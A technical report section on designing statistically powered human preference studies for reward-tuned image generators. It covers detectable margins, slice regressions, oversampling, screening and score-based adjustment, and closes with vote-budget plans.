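The tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made more attractive and more complex pictures, but with more defects. Its win rate on fidelity was 41%, about four standard errors below 50%, which is still significant after correcting for all 20 results in the table. The rate was 40% at two other image shapes, so unlucky seeds probably don't explain the loss. Startsev and colleagues suggest that richer scenes leave more room for small faults. A single question about overall preference could have missed the loss of fidelity, because the aesthetic gain might have outweighed the defects.

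The results near 50% are less informative. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the 95% interval around 49% runs from about 45% to 53%. The match with the prompt may therefore have become moderately worse, although Startsev and colleagues conclude that the visual improvements did not reduce it.

The choice of checkpoints is a weaker part of the protocol. The developers tried between 9 and 30 combinations of settings per model and judged them on 128 separate prompts, looking for the largest gains in aesthetics and complexity without a statistically significant decline elsewhere. With 128 results, a decline counts as significant only if the tuned model wins at most 52, or 41%. A checkpoint with a true fidelity win rate of 41%, like the one they later measured, would pass this check about half the time. Requiring evidence that any loss was below a stated limit would have been safer.

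### Boogu: 4,000 votes among nine models

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image model and the evaluation its developers built to imitate a public leaderboard. They wrote 1,200 prompts, divided among photographic images, rendered text and stylised art. Each of nine models made one image per prompt with a random seed. Annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which models had made them, and could also call both images good or both bad. The developers collected just over 4,000 votes and used them to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each model.

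Nine models form 36 pairs, so each pair received about 111 direct votes. With those votes alone, the minimum detectable margin is 0.13. The joint fit also uses indirect evidence from each model's results against the others. If votes are spread evenly and there are no ties, this makes each comparison about as precise as 500 direct votes would. The minimum detectable margin then falls to 0.063, or about 44 Elo points. Within one of the three prompt categories, the minimum is about 0.11, or 76 points.

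| Evaluation | Prompts | Images per model and prompt | Ratings per comparison | Test or interval | Minimum detectable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saharia and colleagues, DrawBench | about 200 | 8, shown as a set | up to 5,000 from 275 people | 95% intervals | about 0.05 |
| *Imagen 3* | 1,600, 200 or 170 | Not stated | 2,500 from about 50 people | Confidence intervals | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| Startsev and colleagues | 500 | 1 | 1,500, reduced to 500 majorities | Binomial test | 0.06 if many people took part |
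| *Boogu-Image-0.1* | 1,200 | 1 | About 111, plus indirect evidence | Bradley–Terry scores | 0.06 if many people took part |

All four designs could detect the kind of loss that appears late in a tuning run. In the invented run described earlier, only the loss of 0.09, reached 600 steps after the peak, is large enough for most of these evaluations to detect reliably.

### How papers on reward tuning look for side effects

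Papers on reward tuning often use automatic scores to look for damage. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that scores for image quality and human preference on DrawBench held up while the rewarded skills improved. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) and *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) each used 400 test prompts and several reward models, and the second paper treated the reward used for tuning separately from the others. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) raised PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00 with no evident reward hacking on its other automatic measures.

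These checks are sensible, but the other measures may miss the same flaws that the reward misses. Ruling out an average loss of 0.05 with human votes would take about 620 independent votes, and a 400-prompt suite with one vote per prompt provides only 400.

Automatic scoring makes it easy to use many images. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) scored 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, or nearly 17,700 per model. But the size of the gain from tuning depended on the scoring rule. GenEval's official rule accepts images with extra objects, while the reward released with Flow-GRPO requires the exact number. Under the official rule, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.94. Extra objects accounted for 13% of the original model's images and under 3% of each tuned model's, so under the stricter rule the score would have risen from about 0.51 to at least 0.91.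 More images would make either result more precise, but wouldn't show which one better reflects what people want.

Another reason for caution is that the Boogu developers released a version of their model that scored 0.85 on GenEval, and they consider it stronger than a configuration that scored 0.92.

Automatic scores also become less reliable when models are similar. The Imagen 3 paper compared three automatic measures of match with the prompt against human results for 30 pairs of models. VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether an image shows what the prompt describes, gave the same win, loss or tie as people for 80% of pairs, and CLIP did so for 43%. Most disagreements between people and VQAScore or the third measure, Gecko, occurred because one showed a tie and the other showed a difference. Detecting small changes between checkpoints requires telling ties from small differences.

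In *Flow-GRPO*, tuning for human preference without a KL penalty left image quality intact but made the images for each prompt much less varied. A rater who sees only one image from each model per prompt cannot notice this loss, and adding prompts will not necessarily help. The original DrawBench protocol would make the loss visible because it shows eight images at a time, although its two questions don't ask about variety.

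### Human studies of reward-tuned generators

Several of the human studies described earlier report large effects. The table compares these effects with the effects that each study's design could detect, allowing for raters' leanings where the number of raters is known.

| Study | Prompts | Raters | Reported margin | Minimum detectable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDRO, heavily tuned checkpoint against the untuned model | 20 | 21 | −0.30, implied by votes among four images | 0.24 |
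| HPSv3++, against a generator tuned with another reward | 100 | 12 | +0.275 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| Ba and colleagues, against the untuned model | 300 | 10 | +0.26 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| How Many Samples Is RL Worth?, against the best of 16 images from the untuned model | 398 | – | +0.028 if there were no ties | 0.07 |

The range for HPSv3++ covers designs from one vote per prompt to votes from all twelve annotators on every prompt. For Ba and colleagues, the lower value assumes that all ten annotators judged all 300 prompts, and the upper value assumes only 93 votes, which is the number that fits their percentages. The estimates are slightly too high for margins as large as 0.25, because votes vary less when one model usually wins.

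The first three margins are above the detectable level, so these studies were large enough to detect the margins they reported. They would probably miss the smaller changes a careful developer needs to find. A study like the one for HPSv3++ would detect a true margin of 0.05 less than one time in five.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* used the most prompts and reported the smallest margin. Whether that margin can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of ties.

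### What the same studies could find on a slice

An evaluation that can detect a margin of 0.05 over its whole prompt suite may detect only much larger margins on a small group of those prompts. The following estimates are for a single group chosen in advance, with no correction for testing several groups. The Imagen 3 estimates assume one image pair per prompt.

| Evaluation | Slice | Prompts in the slice | Minimum detectable margin |
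|---|---|---|---|
| *Boogu-Image-0.1* | One of three categories | 400 | 0.11 |
| *Imagen 3* on GenAI-Bench | 5% of prompts | 80 | 0.15 |
| Saharia and colleagues, DrawBench | One of 11 categories | about 18 | 0.18 |
| Startsev and colleagues | 5% of prompts | 25 | 0.28 |
| *Imagen 3* on DrawBench | 5% of prompts | 10 | 0.33 |
| When Preference Labels Fall Short | One of four categories | 15 | 0.36 |

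In the running example, the margin on the damaged 5% of prompts is −0.25. With the same 2,500 ratings, the Imagen 3 design would very probably detect that loss on GenAI-Bench but could easily miss it on DrawBench.

GenAI-Bench also has more than 5,000 skill tags on its 1,600 prompts, so an evaluator can form slices by skill without labelling the prompts. A skill that applies to 200 prompts would receive about 310 of the 2,500 ratings, enough to detect a margin of about 0.10. The Imagen 3 developers, however, used a different set of prompts and an automatic score for their main breakdown by skill. The exception was counting, for which people counted the objects in the images. Accuracy fell by an average of 52 percentage points between prompts asking for one object and prompts asking for five.

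The original DrawBench protocol detects losses in small categories better than one might expect from 200 prompts, because each category has eight images per prompt and 25 raters. Correcting for tests of all 11 categories would raise the minimum detectable margin from 0.18 to about 0.23, which is still just below the loss in the running example. Many of the categories suit this purpose, including colours, counting, positions and rendered text. But three group prompts by origin (the DALL·E paper, a critique of DALL·E 2 and Reddit). No category is devoted to hands or to prompts that leave the style open, so damage of either kind would be spread across categories or not appear in the suite at all.

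The GDRO study used only images from a text-rendering task, so it couldn't show whether the heavily tuned checkpoint had also become worse at portraits or landscapes.

### When a small suite is enough

A developer can detect a large difference with few prompts, so a very small suite is enough to show clearly whether a run has collapsed.

The Boogu evaluation shows that a modest number of votes is also enough to rank models that differ widely. It ranked the models it shared with the public LMArena leaderboard in the same order, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.986. This supports using the method to compare competing products, but two checkpoints of one tuning run may differ by much less than the 44 Elo points the evaluation can detect.

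Carefully chosen prompts can help by widening the margin. Saharia and colleagues compared versions of Imagen that encoded the prompt with the language model T5 or with CLIP. On COCO captions, the two versions had similar automatic scores. On DrawBench, people preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories. If people had no preference and the categories were independent, the chance that one version would win all 11 would be about one in 1,000. Part of the contrast may come from the change in measure, since software scored the COCO images and people judged the DrawBench ones.

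Choosing prompts where the change should matter can make a difference much easier to detect. Suppose the true margin is 0.03 on a broad suite of 1,600 prompts but 0.09 on 200 prompts chosen this way. With one image pair per prompt and 2,500 ratings from 50 people, a study would detect the difference about 38% of the time on the broad suite and about 85% of the time on the chosen prompts.

Difficult prompts do not always widen the margin between generators. Imagen 3 had a smaller lead over Stable Diffusion 3 on DrawBench than on GenAI-Bench. The margin on a chosen set of prompts is also not an estimate of the margin on the prompts users write. If a developer tunes a generator for counting and then tests it only on counting prompts, the measured gain will probably be larger than the gain most users see.

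## How to divide a fixed budget of judgments

An evaluator who wants the most precise average should spend every vote on a new, randomly drawn prompt. With 1,000 votes, a slice that makes up 1% of prompts gets about ten votes, too few to detect even a severe regression. Locating a regression takes dozens of votes within one slice, and votes moved there add little to the precision of the average. Several methods reduce this trade-off without eliminating it.

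### Oversampling risky slices

The evaluator can draw extra prompts from slices that tuning may have damaged and correct for this afterwards. This requires a pool of prompts sorted into groups, and an estimate of the share W of users' prompts in each group. The evaluator draws a chosen number of prompts at random from each group, computes the win rate w for each, and weights it by the group's share:

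estimated win rate = W₁w₁ + W₂w₂ + …

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of estimate the stratified human mean. Each group's win rate is correct on average, however many votes the group receives, so the weighted sum is too.

In the running example, the damaged generator wins 25% of votes on a slice containing 5% of prompts and 54% on the rest. Suppose an evaluator puts 200 of 1,000 votes on the slice. The generator is expected to win 50 votes there and 432 elsewhere. Weighting each win rate by its share of prompts gives the correct overall rate, 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 54% = 52.55%. The raw rate of 48.2% would wrongly suggest an overall loss, because the slice received 20% of the votes.

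| Votes on the slice | Votes elsewhere | Standard error of the average | Standard error on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.0157 | 0.061 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.0168 | 0.031 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.0212 | 0.019 |

Giving the slice four times as many votes halves its standard error and raises the standard error of the average by only 7%. Giving it even more votes raises the average's standard error much more.

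Oversampling of this kind does not make the average more precise. Neyman allocation, the classical rule for the most precise average, gives each group votes in proportion to W times the standard deviation of its votes. That standard deviation is close to 0.5 where people are nearly evenly split and smaller where they agree. People agree that the damaged slice's images are worse, so the rule would give that slice 44 votes, slightly fewer than its natural 50.

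The estimated average depends on the weight given to each slice. If the evaluator believes that the slice makes up 7% of prompts instead of 5%, the estimate falls by 0.02 × 0.29, or about 0.006. Sorting a few thousand logged prompts gives a better estimate of the slice's share without using any votes. A prompt that belongs to two oversampled slices has two chances of being drawn, so it should either get a smaller weight or be assigned to only one slice for sampling.

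### Screening slices in two stages

An evaluator who doesn't know which slice is damaged can look briefly at all of them and then concentrate on the suspicious ones. Lee proposes a procedure of this kind:

1. Collect the same small number of votes on each prompt type.
2. Rank the types by the square of their estimated margin and keep the top 10% to 30%.
3. Spend the remaining votes on those types, in proportion to their shares of prompts.
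4. Test for a difference using only the votes from the second stage.

For 20 types, Lee's rule for the first stage implies at least 30 votes each, or 600 in total. Screening helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the models. In Lee's simulations, two-stage screening had more power than proportional sampling when the differences were concentrated and less when they were spread evenly. Screening often kept some of the wrong types, but when the differences were concentrated, the types it kept still accounted for much more than a proportional share of the total squared margin.

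Lee also replayed the procedure on existing human votes. On Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as languages, it did not raise power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, treating each question as a type raised mean power from 0.067 to 0.081 over 15 pairs of models. The largest gain was 0.175, and most pairs did not improve. Lee considers even modest gains meaningful when power is this low, but a test at the 5% level already reports a difference between equal models 5% of the time, so neither method was much use at these budgets.

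Lee suggests using two stages when the top slices hold more than 1.5 times their proportional share of the squared margins. When the margins are estimated, chance alone will usually push the share above this threshold. If 20 slices all have a true margin of zero, the four with the largest squared estimates will hold about 60% of the total, three times their proportional share. An evaluator should compare the observed share with simulations in which all slices have the same true margin before treating it as evidence of concentration.

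An evaluator looking for regressions should also rank the slices differently, keeping those with the lowest win rates for the second stage and testing each one separately. Squaring the difference from 50% treats a win rate of 75% like one of 25%, so the second-stage judgments may go to the slices that improved most. If the second stage includes both improved and regressed slices, their votes can cancel in a single binomial test.

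Suppose one of 20 slices has a true win rate of 35% and the other 19 have 54%. With 60 votes on each slice and a correction for 20 tests, the evaluator detects the loss about a quarter of the time. The evaluator could instead collect 30 votes on each slice, keep the four with the lowest win rates, and collect 150 votes on new prompts for each of those. The 35% slice is among the four about 88% of the time, and the evaluator then has to correct for only four tests. This design uses the same 1,200 votes and detects the loss about 78% of the time overall, but the evaluator learns very little about the 16 slices dropped after 30 votes each.

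These gains depend on having enough votes for the first stage. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that some adaptive methods for choosing the best of many candidates do worse than equal allocation when budgets are small. Their method finds the good candidates with quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then separates them mostly with pairwise comparisons. It may suit a developer choosing among many checkpoints, but it isn't designed to find slices with losses.

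### Choosing pairs with automatic scores

An automatic score can help choose which image pairs people judge. The evaluator makes pairs for a large pool of prompts, scores both images in each pair, and subtracts the comparison model's score from the tuned model's. They then sort the pairs into five or ten bins by this difference, draw from each bin in proportion to its size, and weight the human results by bin size. This prevents the sample from containing, by chance, too many pairs in which one model scores higher.

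Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems. Every item had a human label. They gave each method about a quarter of the labels and compared its estimate with the average of all of them. On the preference data, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large without bins as with ten bins. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the scores, so bins based on a useless score do little harm.

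They also tested whether adjusting the human average with the same scores would reduce the error further. After sampling from ten bins, even the best possible linear adjustment reduced the squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27%, because sampling had already used most of the information in the scores. With a single bin, the adjustment reduced the error on the preference data by about 5% to 38%.

Unequal quotas were riskier. For the question-answering systems, taking more labels from bins where the automatic score seemed uncertain reduced the squared error by as much as 49.5% in some cases and raised it by as much as 71.7% in others. In the worst case, the score rated the answers in one bin as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Unequal quotas offer little benefit for pairwise votes near an even split, because the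 votes vary about equally in every bin.

With 250 labels per system, unequal quotas gave more accurate estimates for 13 of the 19 systems but picked the true best system less often, in 97.2% of simulations compared with 99.1% for proportional quotas. A developer comparing several checkpoints should use proportional quotas unless past votes show that another rule picks the best checkpoint more often.

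Some methods use a pilot to set each bin's quota, then pool all the labels. If the pilot labels from one bin happen to agree, the method collects few more there, so the chance agreement keeps a large weight in the final average. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the question-answering systems, 95% intervals computed in the usual way from such data contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Lee's procedure avoids this problem by testing only the second-stage votes.

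*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a library called GLIDE, which includes a sampler that draws each item independently. This sampler meets its budget only on average, so a single run can exceed it. Fixed quotas are safer when the number of votes is strictly limited.

### Adjusting the human average with a score

An evaluator who has not used score bins can adjust the average afterwards:

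adjusted win rate = human win rate in the sample + λ × (average score difference in the pool − average score difference in the sample).

Suppose the tuned model wins 53% of the sampled votes. It scores 0.10 higher than the comparison model on the sampled pairs, but only 0.06 higher over the whole pool. The sample seems to favour it slightly, so with λ = 0.2 the adjusted win rate is 0.53 − 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.522, or 52.2%.

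If the sample is random and λ is fixed, even a badly wrong score doesn't bias the result. The sample's mean score difference equals the pool's on average, so the term in brackets averages zero whatever the score measures. Estimating λ from the same votes can introduce a small bias, especially when there are few votes.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that the adjusted estimate can be less precise than the human average alone if λ is badly chosen. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the best λ and shows that, with a very large pool, the share of human labels it saves is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves about 9%. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) found that a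 small pilot with both human and automatic labels correctly predicted the saving.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning. If the evaluator scores N pairs and the scores explain a share R² of the variance in human votes, then n votes are as good as n* votes without scores when

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) notes that rater noise remains even with a perfect automatic score. With the variance components used throughout, a score that predicted exactly what share of people prefer each image would explain the 0.13 due to prompts and seeds but not the 0.12 due to raters, so R² for single votes could not exceed 0.13/0.25 = 0.52.

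| Correlation between score difference and a single vote | R² | Votes equivalent to 3,000, with 30,000 scored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 2,755 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2,308 |
| 0.72 (the ceiling) | 0.52 | 1,519 |

Making 27,000 extra image pairs costs $270 at the earlier illustrative price of one cent each. Even with the perfect score, the method would save only about $148 on votes at ten cents each. It makes more sense when ratings are expensive or when the developer has already made and scored the images for an automatic evaluation.

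Kim also shows how to collect fewer human ratings in groups where the score predicts them well. This reduced the number of ratings needed by up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but by only about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. The method could miss overoptimisation, because tuning may have exploited the score in a group where it used to predict ratings well.

### Why the tuned reward may be the wrong score

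After overoptimisation, the reward used in tuning may be the least useful score for these methods, although it is the obvious candidate because the developer already has it. If tuning has raised the reward by the same amount on every prompt, the rise cancels out of the adjustment, but the reward then gives no information about which images people prefer. If the generator's worst images get the highest rewards, the reward may even be negatively correlated with human votes.

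In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt asked only for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of tuning against HPSv3, the generator added a person, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score.

λ can also become outdated. If a developer sets it when the correlation is 0.5 and reuses it on a later checkpoint where the correlation is zero, the adjusted average has 25% more variance than the average of the human votes alone, assuming a large pool. At a correlation of −0.3, it has 55% more. Re-estimating λ at each checkpoint avoids most of this increase, and even a negative correlation can then reduce the number of human votes needed.

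A score not used in tuning is a better choice, though it may share some of the reward's blind spots. In Hong and colleagues' tests, even combining several rewards only partly prevented artefacts. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* treats improvements confined to the tuned reward as a sign of reward hacking. Prompts on which the tuned reward rose but an independent score fell are therefore good candidates for slices. People should then judge images from new prompts of that type.

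### Prompts chosen to widen the margin

Choosing prompts where one model is expected to win by a wide margin reduces the number of votes needed, but can misrepresent the average win rate across all prompts. Suppose tuning changes nothing on half of users' prompts and gives a 60% win rate on the other half. The overall win rate is then 55%, which takes 785 votes on randomly chosen prompts to detect, while detecting the 60% win rate on the affected half takes only 196.

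The smaller study can estimate the overall average only by assuming that the other half is unchanged. If the win rate in that half is 45%, the overall win rate is 52.5%, not 55%, and collecting more votes on the chosen prompts won't reveal the error. Lee similarly warns that margins from curated benchmarks may not transfer to open-ended use, and advises planning conservatively.

Selecting prompts can also remove those on which overoptimisation makes images worse. Wiles and colleagues' filter for consistent ratings might do this. Curated prompts are therefore most useful for comparing versions of a generator on a known skill. The evaluator should report results on them separately, or include them as an oversampled group with a known share of the prompt population and also judge a random sample of the remaining prompts.

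### A plan for the running example

A developer wants to detect the average margin of +0.0255 and to find the damaged slice if it is one of 20 named in advance. The plan has three parts:

| Purpose | Prompts and votes | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3,000 random prompts, one vote each | 3,000 |
| Named slices | 60 extra prompts for each of 20 slices, one vote each | 1,200 |
| Confirmation | 200 new prompts for each of up to two suspected losses | 400 |

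The first part of the budget is about 3,000 votes (1.96/0.0255²), each on a new image pair with a fresh seed. The second part gives each slice the 60 votes needed to detect a 25% win rate after correcting for 20 tests.

In this example, a developer who labels the random prompts by slice would detect the damage from those prompts alone. The damaged 5% will have about 150 votes, and the extra prompts raise this to 210, which makes detection almost certain. The 1,200 extra votes matter for rarer slices. A slice with 1% of prompts has only about 30 random votes, and the extra 60 reduce its minimum detectable margin from 0.35 to 0.20. A developer who needs only 60 votes on each slice can count the random votes first and then collect only enough extra votes to reach 60.

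The extra votes also make the estimate of the average more precise if they are properly weighted. If the other 19 slices each make up 1% of prompts, the first 4,200 votes estimate the average as precisely as about 3,500 random ones, and power to detect the gain rises from 80% to about 85%.

These figures assume that each vote comes from a different person. If people's overall leanings have a variance of 0.01, collecting the 3,000 random votes from 300 people, ten votes each, would reduce the power from 80% to 67%, while collecting them from 1,000 people, three votes each, would reduce it to 77%. The developer should also avoid giving one person several votes on the same slice.

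If a slice shows a significant loss, the first estimate may have exaggerated the damage, so the 200 confirmation votes are used to retest that slice with new seeds and raters. This is enough votes to detect a win rate of 40%.

The plan is much weaker if the damaged slice is not on the list. The slice would make up about 8% of the random prompts the tuned model lost, compared with 5% of all random prompts, so someone reading the losses could easily overlook it. Anyone who notices a pattern can test it with the confirmation votes.

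Collecting all 4,600 votes takes 23 hours of raters' time at the median of 18 seconds per task that Otani and colleagues measured, or 114 hours at Gecko's average of 89 seconds. If 21% of judgments are ties, as Lee found in close chatbot comparisons, the developer needs about 5,800 judgments to get 4,600 votes that aren't ties. That takes 29 hours at the faster rate or 144 hours at the slower one.

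### What to give up with 1,000 votes

A budget of 1,000 votes takes 5 hours at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Even if the developer spends all of them on the average, the power to detect the gain of 0.0255 is only 36%. That aim is the first to give up. A developer who mainly wants to know whether tuning has done serious harm could divide the votes like this:

- 300 votes on random prompts, which can detect an average margin of about 0.08;
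- 540 votes on the ten riskiest slices, 54 on each, enough to detect a 25% win rate after correcting for ten tests;
- 160 votes to confirm one suspected loss, enough to detect a 39% win rate.

If the damaged slice is among the ten, the developer will detect it about 90% of the time, counting the 15 or so random votes that also fall on it. The other ten slices get no extra votes, so the developer cannot claim they are unharmed.

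Spreading the 540 votes over all 20 slices would give each slice 27, too few to detect most of the severe losses. If the decision depends only on the average, all 1,000 votes should go to random prompts, which reduces the minimum detectable margin to 0.044. Judging 100 prompts ten times each would work poorly both for detecting losses in individual slices and for measuring the average.

### What to decide in advance and what to report

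Many of the calculations in this plan are valid only if the evaluator makes certain choices before seeing any votes:

- the two checkpoints, the image settings and the way seeds are drawn;
- the source of the prompts, a written rule for each slice, and its share of users' prompts;
- the wording of the question, the treatment of ties, the rules for accepting raters, and the maximum number of votes per person;
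- the smallest average change that matters and the largest acceptable loss on each slice;
- the number of votes in each part, the tests and corrections, and the result that triggers a confirmation study;
- any automatic score, with its bins or the method for estimating λ.

The report should then give the number of prompts, image pairs, votes and raters, overall and for each slice. It should include ties, the weighted and unweighted win rates, and the interval and minimum detectable margin for each result. It should also list the slices without a significant loss, since an even split of 90 votes still has a 95% interval from about 40% to 60%. If a study was too small to detect the change of interest, Lee recommends calling it underpowered rather than suggesting that the models are equal.

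Otani and colleagues found that papers often leave out raters' pay and qualifications, and interface details such as image size. These details can affect the result. For example, a rater who sees a small thumbnail may miss a sixth finger that is obvious at full size. Their template covers the study's design, but the evaluator should also release the individual votes, labelled by prompt, image pair and rater. Any repeat votes would help other researchers estimate the variance components for their own studies.
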